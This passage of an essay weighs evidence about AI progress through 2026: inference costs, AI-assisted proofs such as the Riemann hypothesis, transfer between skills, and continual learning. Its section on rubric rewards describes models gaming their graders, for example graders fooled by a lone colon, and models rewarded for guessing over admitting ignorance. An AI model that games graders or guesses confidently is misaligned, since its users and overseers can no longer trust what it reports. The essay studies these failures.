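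Ord concluded more broadly that inference was the only kind of scaling left, because pretraining had stalled too. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 count against this, unless the recent drop is a measurement artefact, as he suspects. Money spent on long reasoning can also produce more than a single answer, because Gwern's loop turns the successful chains into training data.

### What a task costs compared with a person

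In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether AI agents were becoming too expensive to use. He used a chart from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. He calculated an hourly rate by dividing the spending limit at which each model reached a given length by that length.

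At their cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The models cost far more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the limit of its range. Ord suspected that the OpenAI figures were too high, because METR had estimated them from o1's prices. But he concluded that some of the increase in the length of tasks models could complete came from spending that users couldn't sustain.

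Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that rising costs don't show this. People also charge more for longer jobs, so the relevant measure is the model's cost as a share of the human cost. If a new model does tasks twice as long for twice the money, it is no closer to costing more than a person would. The essay's charts illustrate the distinction with invented data.

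METR's more recent data supports the reply. When frontier models succeed at tasks near the limit of their range, the computation typically costs about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen as the tasks have become longer. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's figures are much higher because he divided a spending limit, which has to cover the longest and most expensive tasks a model attempts, by the length of a more typical task.

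The 3% figure covers only successful runs. If half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the true figure is about 6%, and someone still has to identify the failures. For work that is hard to check, that person's time may cost more than the computation.

The price of a given level of ability also falls, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At a tenfold annual fall, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than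 in general use.

The first success remains expensive even as prices fall, but this expense matters less for superintelligence than for ordinary business. A company that wants AI to do AI research can afford to pay a great deal for one good idea. However, the high cost of the most capable systems would limit how many could work at once, and so how quickly they could improve their successors.

### When spending can't keep growing

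Logarithmic returns give steady progress only while effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Part of the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate comes from spending, which grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on computing this year would have to spend about $1 trillion a year in five years and about $95 trillion a year in ten, which is most of what the world economy produces today. Growth in spending will therefore have to slow sharply, probably in the early 2030s, even if investors stay enthusiastic and power stations and chip factories are built on time.

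If spending then stayed level, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year. A hundredfold increase, enough to raise a typical benchmark score from 20% to 80%, would take about three years instead of two. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. It could also be milder if AI systems could by then find better algorithms faster than people do.

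## Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Reinforcement learning and choosing the best of several attempts both work best when a program can judge the result, but most jobs have no such program. A model that practises on proofs and code might also get better at choosing a research question or planning a mission to Mars, or it might only get very good at mathematics and programming. Most of the dispute over superintelligence depends on which of these happens.

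Amodei is almost sure that skill carries over, because he thinks varied training produces general ability. If he is right, models should keep getting better at hard-to-check work as they master mathematics, even if that work lags behind. Ruthenis expects models' abilities to stay close to the tasks they have practised. If so, the gap between their skill at mathematics and their skill at, say, running a research programme should remain however good they get at mathematics.

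Tasks can be more or less checkable. No program can check a forecast when someone makes it, for example, but many forecasts prove right or wrong within months.

### Six months of mathematics

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. It used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

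On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results. Some have formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus to an extreme height at one moment, but the conjecture says that such focusing can't last, so at a typical moment it is far weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the new proof covers every dimension and that its key is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension.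 One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians did not prove its three-dimensional case until 2025. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day.

In theoretical computer science, an internal Anthropic model refuted two assumptions about how fast certain problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially as n² for the first and n³ for the second, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof that both can be solved faster, and published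 it on October 5 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*.

The exponents fall only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves about 1% of the work on a million numbers and would halve it only for lists of about 10^376 numbers. The improvement is too small to be useful in practice, but the result matters because it removes a supposed barrier. OpenAI's models also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption on which hundreds of papers rely, and checked that proof in Lean.

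### The route to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extended to complex numbers. The hypothesis says that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2.

The positions of these zeros control how far the frequency of prime numbers differs from what is expected. For example, a standard formula predicts the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, with an error of about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than √x. Mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

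In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to the paper, which lists Claude as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. His guidance was mostly encouragement, such as telling Claude to keep going. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

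OpenAI's October 6 release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they lie. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn, who came up with some of the ideas the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that even this weaker statement would require new concepts.

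Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working with Claude for months. His timeline of the final push starts with an argument that OpenAI published that day, which he recognised as a version of a method due to Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had used it on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the task is to bound the number N of solutions to an equation in a finite number system. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

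1. Construct a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but is zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to have multiplicity m, which means roughly that the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too.
3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so mN ≤ D and therefore N ≤ D/m. A high multiplicity gives a tight bound.

The ordinary integers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, because a counterpart would require something like differentiating whole numbers. Alpöge knew a simpler setting that combined two very different ideas, one of them new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. There they considered chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could imitate one degree of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts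 for a sum over prime powers up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

Alpöge says this was one of dozens of such contributions and that near the end "Claude far outpaced me" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. So Alpöge supplied the overall strategy, and Claude supplied much of the technical knowledge and some of the decisive ideas. They had the full result on November 16, including a generalisation of the hypothesis to a larger family of functions.

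### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge announced the proof on November 20 but didn't publish it as a paper. A version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. His short sketch of the argument made no sense to experts. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

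Lean's verdict was enough, though, and the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
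3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions.

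Volunteers then tried to shorten the proof by deleting and tidying code. Anthropic's Luke Sernau, several colleagues and Claude rewrote it instead.

| Version | Date (2026) | Lines, including comments |
|---|---|---|
| Original | November 20 | 17.5 million |
| After trimming by volunteers | November 26 | 13.7 million |
| Readable rewrite | November 25 | 478,000 |
| Compact rewrite | November 25 | 113,000 |

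The compact version has about 76,000 lines of actual code, which would fill about 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of code to text. It passed the same kinds of checks as the original. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but an ordinary computer can compile the compact version in one or two hours.

Nobody yet understands the proof well. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but as of November 22 the guide still reduced the main step to thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, notes that two days after its release the readable version had hardly shrunk,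 despite more than 2,000 further changes. He thinks a bigger conceptual step is missing.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that something people can't understand isn't a proof. This is a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way. But their complaint points to a gap between two skills within one project. AI produced a correct proof, which Lean could check, long before it produced a good explanation, which Lean can't check.

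### Deep Blue or enriched uranium

Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

Quanta Magazine agrees that this result seems to have required its human guide, but says this sets it apart from other recent AI results. People contributed very different amounts to the year's discoveries:

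| Result (2026) | AI system | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | OpenAI's general-purpose model | chose a set of problems to try and checked the proof |
| Bound on the zeta function's zeros, August | Claude | posed the problem, encouraged Claude and checked the result |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | internal Anthropic model | simplified and strengthened the proof |
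| Local smoothing, October | OpenAI's models | OpenAI credits no individual |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | Alpöge supplied the strategy and guided the work |

So human guidance can't explain AI's success in mathematics in general. The more independent results also used ideas people had published, but so do human proofs.

Marcus also stresses Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people wrote over several years. Biology and business have no such library. But the original Riemann proof was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only 6.6% of it was the final argument. The rest built the tools the argument needed, many of which Mathlib lacked. The model therefore wrote most of its own library. That weakens Marcus's point only for fields that people can formalise, which leaves out many.

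His comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was general-purpose. However, developers train such models heavily on mathematics, so their mathematical skill can still come from practice in that field.

Yudkowsky sees the same event as a warning. He says that for thirty years people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody can object that the companies picked a famous problem that happened to be easy for machines. He thinks the methods should extend to "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium isn't yet fit for a bomb, but the same process could enrich it further.

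Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less about mathematics than they seem to. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and Yudkowsky's claim is explicitly about things one can test. Both views predict superhuman mathematics, so achieving it wouldn't show which is right. They disagree about how much else can be tested. AI research is partly testable, but choosing good questions still takes judgement.

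The proof provides some evidence about that kind of judgement. When Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, no checker could have verified that the idea was promising. Training with rewards for finished proofs has apparently given models some sense of which unfinished ideas to pursue, as Kokotajlo predicted and Ruthenis doubted. Skill at checkable tasks appears to carry over to uncheckable choices here, though this evidence is limited to mathematics, and Alpöge chose the overall direction. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that such models could still struggle to plan a wedding.

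### Work that people have to grade

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings.

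Judges found much the same faults in the agents' two machine-learning papers, so the results of that small experiment look less like bad luck. But the grades weren't low. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of Epoch AI's standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so the 17-point difference in real work didn't show up in the scores that machines can calculate. Skill at checkable tasks seems to bring some skill at research, but benchmark scores don't show how much.

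Knowing when not to answer is another skill that has lagged in some models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Despite its skill in mathematics, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of those cases, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

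A simple reward can encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing beats saying "I don't know" only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The low rates of the Gemini models show that the weakness isn't inherent in language models, but developers have to train it away deliberately.

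METR's figures for the length of tasks that models can complete raise a similar problem, because METR chose tasks that a program can score. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, from 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated many of their tasks for 16 signs of messiness, such as mistakes that can't be undone or a situation that other people's actions can change. The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. That favours Amodei's prediction of a lag over a permanent barrier, at least for tasks as messy as those METR tested.

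Even in programming, automatic tests miss some of what makes code usable. Later in 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read the code and found none of it ready to use. Code that passed the tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time to fix missing documentation, thin test coverage and poor style. That model is now old, but the experiment shows why a horizon based on automatic scoring will overstate what a model can finish unaided.

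### Forecasts, diagnoses and arguments

Outside mathematics, AI has done best in fields where results can be measured but no proof checker exists. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

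Forecasting requires weighing incomplete and conflicting evidence about politics or business, which is very unlike proving theorems, so this progress counts against the idea that models excel only in formal subjects. But every forecasting question eventually gets a definite answer, so a developer can train a model on thousands of old questions whose answers it hasn't seen. Progress in forecasting therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim about anything one can test, but is weaker evidence about work that never gets a definite answer.

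Results are similar in medicine, which Marcus contrasts with mathematics. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in October 2026, compares the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

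An AI system that diagnoses better than doctors, without anything like Lean to check its answers, is a problem for Marcus's argument. However, each simulated case came with a known diagnosis and accurate answers to every question. Real patients forget symptoms, fail to take their pills and often get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. The study shows that models can reason well about medicine, but not that they can care for patients in practice.

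Persuasion has no correct answer, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds or give money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Models can therefore become superhuman at a social skill. But persuading someone isn't the same as giving them good advice, and a developer who rewards a model for persuasion may end up with worse advice.

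### Training on maths and testing elsewhere

None of these results shows where the skill came from. A model that forecasts well may have learned to do so from mathematics, human text or practice at forecasting. To separate these causes, researchers have to train the same model in different ways and compare the results.

For their 2025 paper *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had become better at maths had not improved much at other things. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-14B by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, using only maths problems. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the one trained by imitation often got worse in them. Imitation changed the network's internal representations far more, which may be why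 it damaged other skills.

This experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on maths can improve performance on other tasks, and it suggests that some earlier failures of transfer were due to the training method. But the other tasks were programming, science questions, planning and following instructions, and most of these tests have answers that a program can check. The experiment therefore shows transfer between kinds of checkable task more than from checkable tasks to the rest.

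A second 2025 study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. The models improved at maths, programming and science even when they practised on other fields, but they improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they practised on those directly. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining had covered the first three fields thoroughly and the others hardly at all.

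If that is right, transfer depends on how much people have written about a field as well as on whether anyone can check the work. Law, medicine and management would then be good candidates, since people have written so much about them. A new approach to AI would be a poor one, because nobody has written about it yet. Cheng and colleagues' result with BoxNet is evidence against this view, since practice on maths helped with a planning task that the base model rarely solved. These experiments all used small models and short training, so we don't yet know how far skills transfer in the largest models, and only the companies can test it.

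### Rewards without a checker

Developers needn't rely on transfer alone. They can also train on hard-to-check tasks directly if another model grades the attempts. The simplest approach is to ask the grader for a mark out of ten, but such marks are vague and inconsistent. A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For a medical question, the list might ask whether the answer tells the patient to go to hospital, names the likely cause and avoids recommending a dangerous drug. The grader answers yes or no to each, and the reward is

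r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. An answer that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but misses one with a weight of 2 earns 0.8.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, also from 2025. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a small model trained with rubrics scored roughly 30% higher than one trained with simple marks. That is a real gain in a field without a proof checker, but HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model as the grader, so the training closely resembled the test. A doctor might have judged the improvement differently.

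The main risk is that the model learns to get high scores from the grader rather than to give good answers. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus a random error, both normally distributed, and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring answers. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of the apparent improvement is real and half comes from picking answers that the grader overrated. Random errors leave the real gain in place, but a systematic error is worse because training can exploit it repeatedly. The 2025 study *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that model graders often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:".

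Developers can fix such crude tricks once they know about them, but a shared bias is harder to remove. In Epoch AI's trial, models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model with that preference graded its successor's work during training, the successor would learn to write more like existing models. Such a grader would also tend to miss the faults that models showed in Epoch AI's research tasks, such as reusing old ideas and settling for a first attempt.

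## Can these models learn on the job from little experience?

Whether a program or another model grades the attempts, training stops before people start using the model, and its weights (another word for parameters) stay fixed from then on. A model that a law firm has used for six months has no more information about the firm than it had on the first day, unless someone gives it that information again.

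This complaint combines two separate issues. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to learn something. Waymo's driving software keeps learning but needs millions of miles of driving. A model that works out a new game in a hundred moves and forgets it when the session ends learns efficiently but not continually.

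Language models look far less sample-efficient than people. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words, has read nearly 70,000 times as much. By LeCun's count, which includes what children see, children take in more data than language models, but that doesn't explain how a student learns tax law from a few books.

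### Why drill a model in Excel?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites AI companies' spending as evidence that models don't yet learn well on the job. The companies pay other firms to build environments where models practice using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever need. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't.

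Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that someone would have to build a training process for the way this one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task. Human workers are valuable, he argues, because nobody has to build a new training process for each task they take on.

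The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. One reason is that the practice environments may be there for variety, as Amodei says. Another is that even a company that expected its models to learn on the job within three years would want to sell one that can use Excel today, and teaching that skill once costs less than having every copy relearn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. His argument is stronger for skills specific to one laboratory or one boss, which no developer can teach in advance. He expects human-level continual learning to arrive 5 to 10 years after the first products that claim to have it.

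### Between evolution and a lifetime

When Patel raised the problem in February 2026, Amodei replied that pretraining should be compared with something between human evolution and individual learning, rather than with a person's education. His reason was that a language model starts from random numbers, whereas a baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places a model's learning from context, the text available to it during a task, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

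The small size of the human genome weakens this analogy. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution can't have given people anything like the knowledge that a model gets from pretraining. It must mostly have given them a good way of learning, which critics say the models lack.

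It also gave them useful biases. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may just be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world". That could explain how quickly they learn to recognise faces, but it's a less convincing explanation of how they learn algebra.

But Amodei's case doesn't depend on the analogy. He thinks that broad knowledge from training, plus learning within the context, may be enough for his "country of geniuses". He also thinks there is a good chance that developers will solve continual learning within one or two years.

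### What fits in a context

Learning within a context can be real learning, and the simplest case shows how it works without any change to the weights. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the model has to predict y for a new x. Ordinary training would fit a line y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent, the algorithm that trains networks, gives

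w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

where η is the step size. The prediction for the new x is therefore η(x₁x·y₁ + x₂x·y₂ + …). With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w is 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

A transformer can get the same result through attention, which lets one token use information from earlier ones. It multiplies the new x by each earlier x, weights each earlier answer by the result, and adds up the weighted answers. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such training step. A network with 100 layers could imitate about 100 steps this way in a single pass, whereas real training takes many thousands.

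Amodei said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. That seems about right, since reading them at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Six months of full-time reading would come to about 20 million tokens. Patel pointed out that contexts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but have grown little since. He added that people find models get worse at using very long ones. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and then find the memory to run them.

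A long context takes a lot of memory. For every token in the context, a transformer stores numbers in every layer so that later tokens can attend to it. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-3-70B, these take up about 330 kilobytes per token. One user's million tokens would need 330 gigabytes, more than four 80-gigabyte chips can hold, and 20 million would need 6.6 terabytes.

Programming suits this kind of learning because the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei said that a model's lack of a year's experience at the company is not among the main complaints he hears about Claude Code. Patel replied that few other jobs have such a record. He has tried using models to pick the best clips from interview transcripts and rates their work about seven out of ten, but he can't help them improve as he would a human employee.

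### A textbook in a language nobody taught it

Byrnes (2026) doubts that a longer context could ever replace learning that changes the weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another network learn the Atari game Breakout. The other network starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds of training. The transformer learns to predict the other network's moves, and then its weights are frozen. To imitate the rest of the learning process, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights.

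Byrnes thinks a language model can't, in practice, imitate what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps, because the only way to find out is to run the algorithm, which is no longer imitation. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but not the process of that person spending years building a field that isn't in the training data.

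Byrnes imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because nearly every sentence in them would connect one unknown concept to another, and the model can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrix multiplication. For each token it writes, it has only one pass through its layers to make sense of the material. He argues that notes don't help because the model has to read them "with fresh eyes" every time, whereas a student's notes help her because her brain changed while she was writing them.

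One commenter replied that writing gets around the limit on layers. The model can work out an idea in its last layers, write down a simple explanation, and read it with its first layers at the next step. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just another page of the textbook, and that no textbook is good enough. Nobody has tested this, so it isn't clear how many new concepts a model can build on top of one another.

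The commenter also doubted that AI research requires learning on this scale, because models already have the knowledge of statistics, computer science and engineering it relies on, which matters for the indirect route. Byrnes says his post doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence, and he leaves aside whether a program that kept retraining a model could work.

### Notes, databases and new weights

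The simplest substitute for continual learning is a memory file. An agent writes down what it has learned and reads the file before its next task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do this well by scoring them on later tasks that they attempt with their notes. Some of these tasks would be unrelated to the notes, so that the models learn when to ignore them. A penalty for length would keep the file from outgrowing the context window. The proposal doesn't yet include an experiment.

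A model can also manage its context as it works. With Context-Folding, an agent starts a side branch for each subtask and replaces the finished branch with a short summary. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this makes the active context about ten times smaller. With retrieval, a program stores the full record outside the context, and the model searches it for what it needs.

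Byrnes objects that looking up facts isn't the same as understanding them. He imagines giving a man from 30,000 BC a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and asking him to invent a cheaper laser sensor. The man could look up the safety limit for a pulsed laser but wouldn't know what a laser was. This argument is good for new fields of science but weaker for most jobs. Much of what a video editor learns in six months is what the boss and the audience like, and a model that already understands video editing can use notes about that, although whatever the boss can't put into words is harder to learn.

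Developers can also retrain the model on what its copies have experienced at work. A reader of Patel's essay pointed out that this could make up for poor sample efficiency. If a person learns a job in six months and a model needs 1,000 times as much experience, 10,000 copies working at once would collect it in about 18 days. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 wars. Learning the tastes of a particular boss has the same problem.

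Retraining a network on new material also tends to damage what it already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce the damage by mixing in old data, but then every update requires more computation.

Adding a small correction to the weights takes fewer computing resources. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to produce such a correction from a document almost instantly, without the usual training. A commenter on Byrnes's post offered it as evidence that language models are catching up. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual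 learning, by which he means learning that keeps building on itself, as AlphaZero's did over its games.

### Puzzles that nobody can study for

The best-known tests of learning from few examples are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet began designing in 2019. Developers can prepare a model for most exams by training it on similar questions. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) calls generalisation to novel tasks "the essence of intelligence" and contrasts it with skill at tasks one can prepare for.

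In ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape and turn it blue. A ten-by-ten grid can be filled with ten colours in 10^100 ways, so guessing won't work.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take when they first see the game. A model gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

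| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | best contest entry | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with added software | 75% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best frontier model | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
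| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) gives the figure for o3, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the one for the best contest entry. Contest entries have much less computation than frontier models. A start-up called Poetiq achieved the 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Users were complaining about the model's faults that month, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

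### Thirty points for remembering

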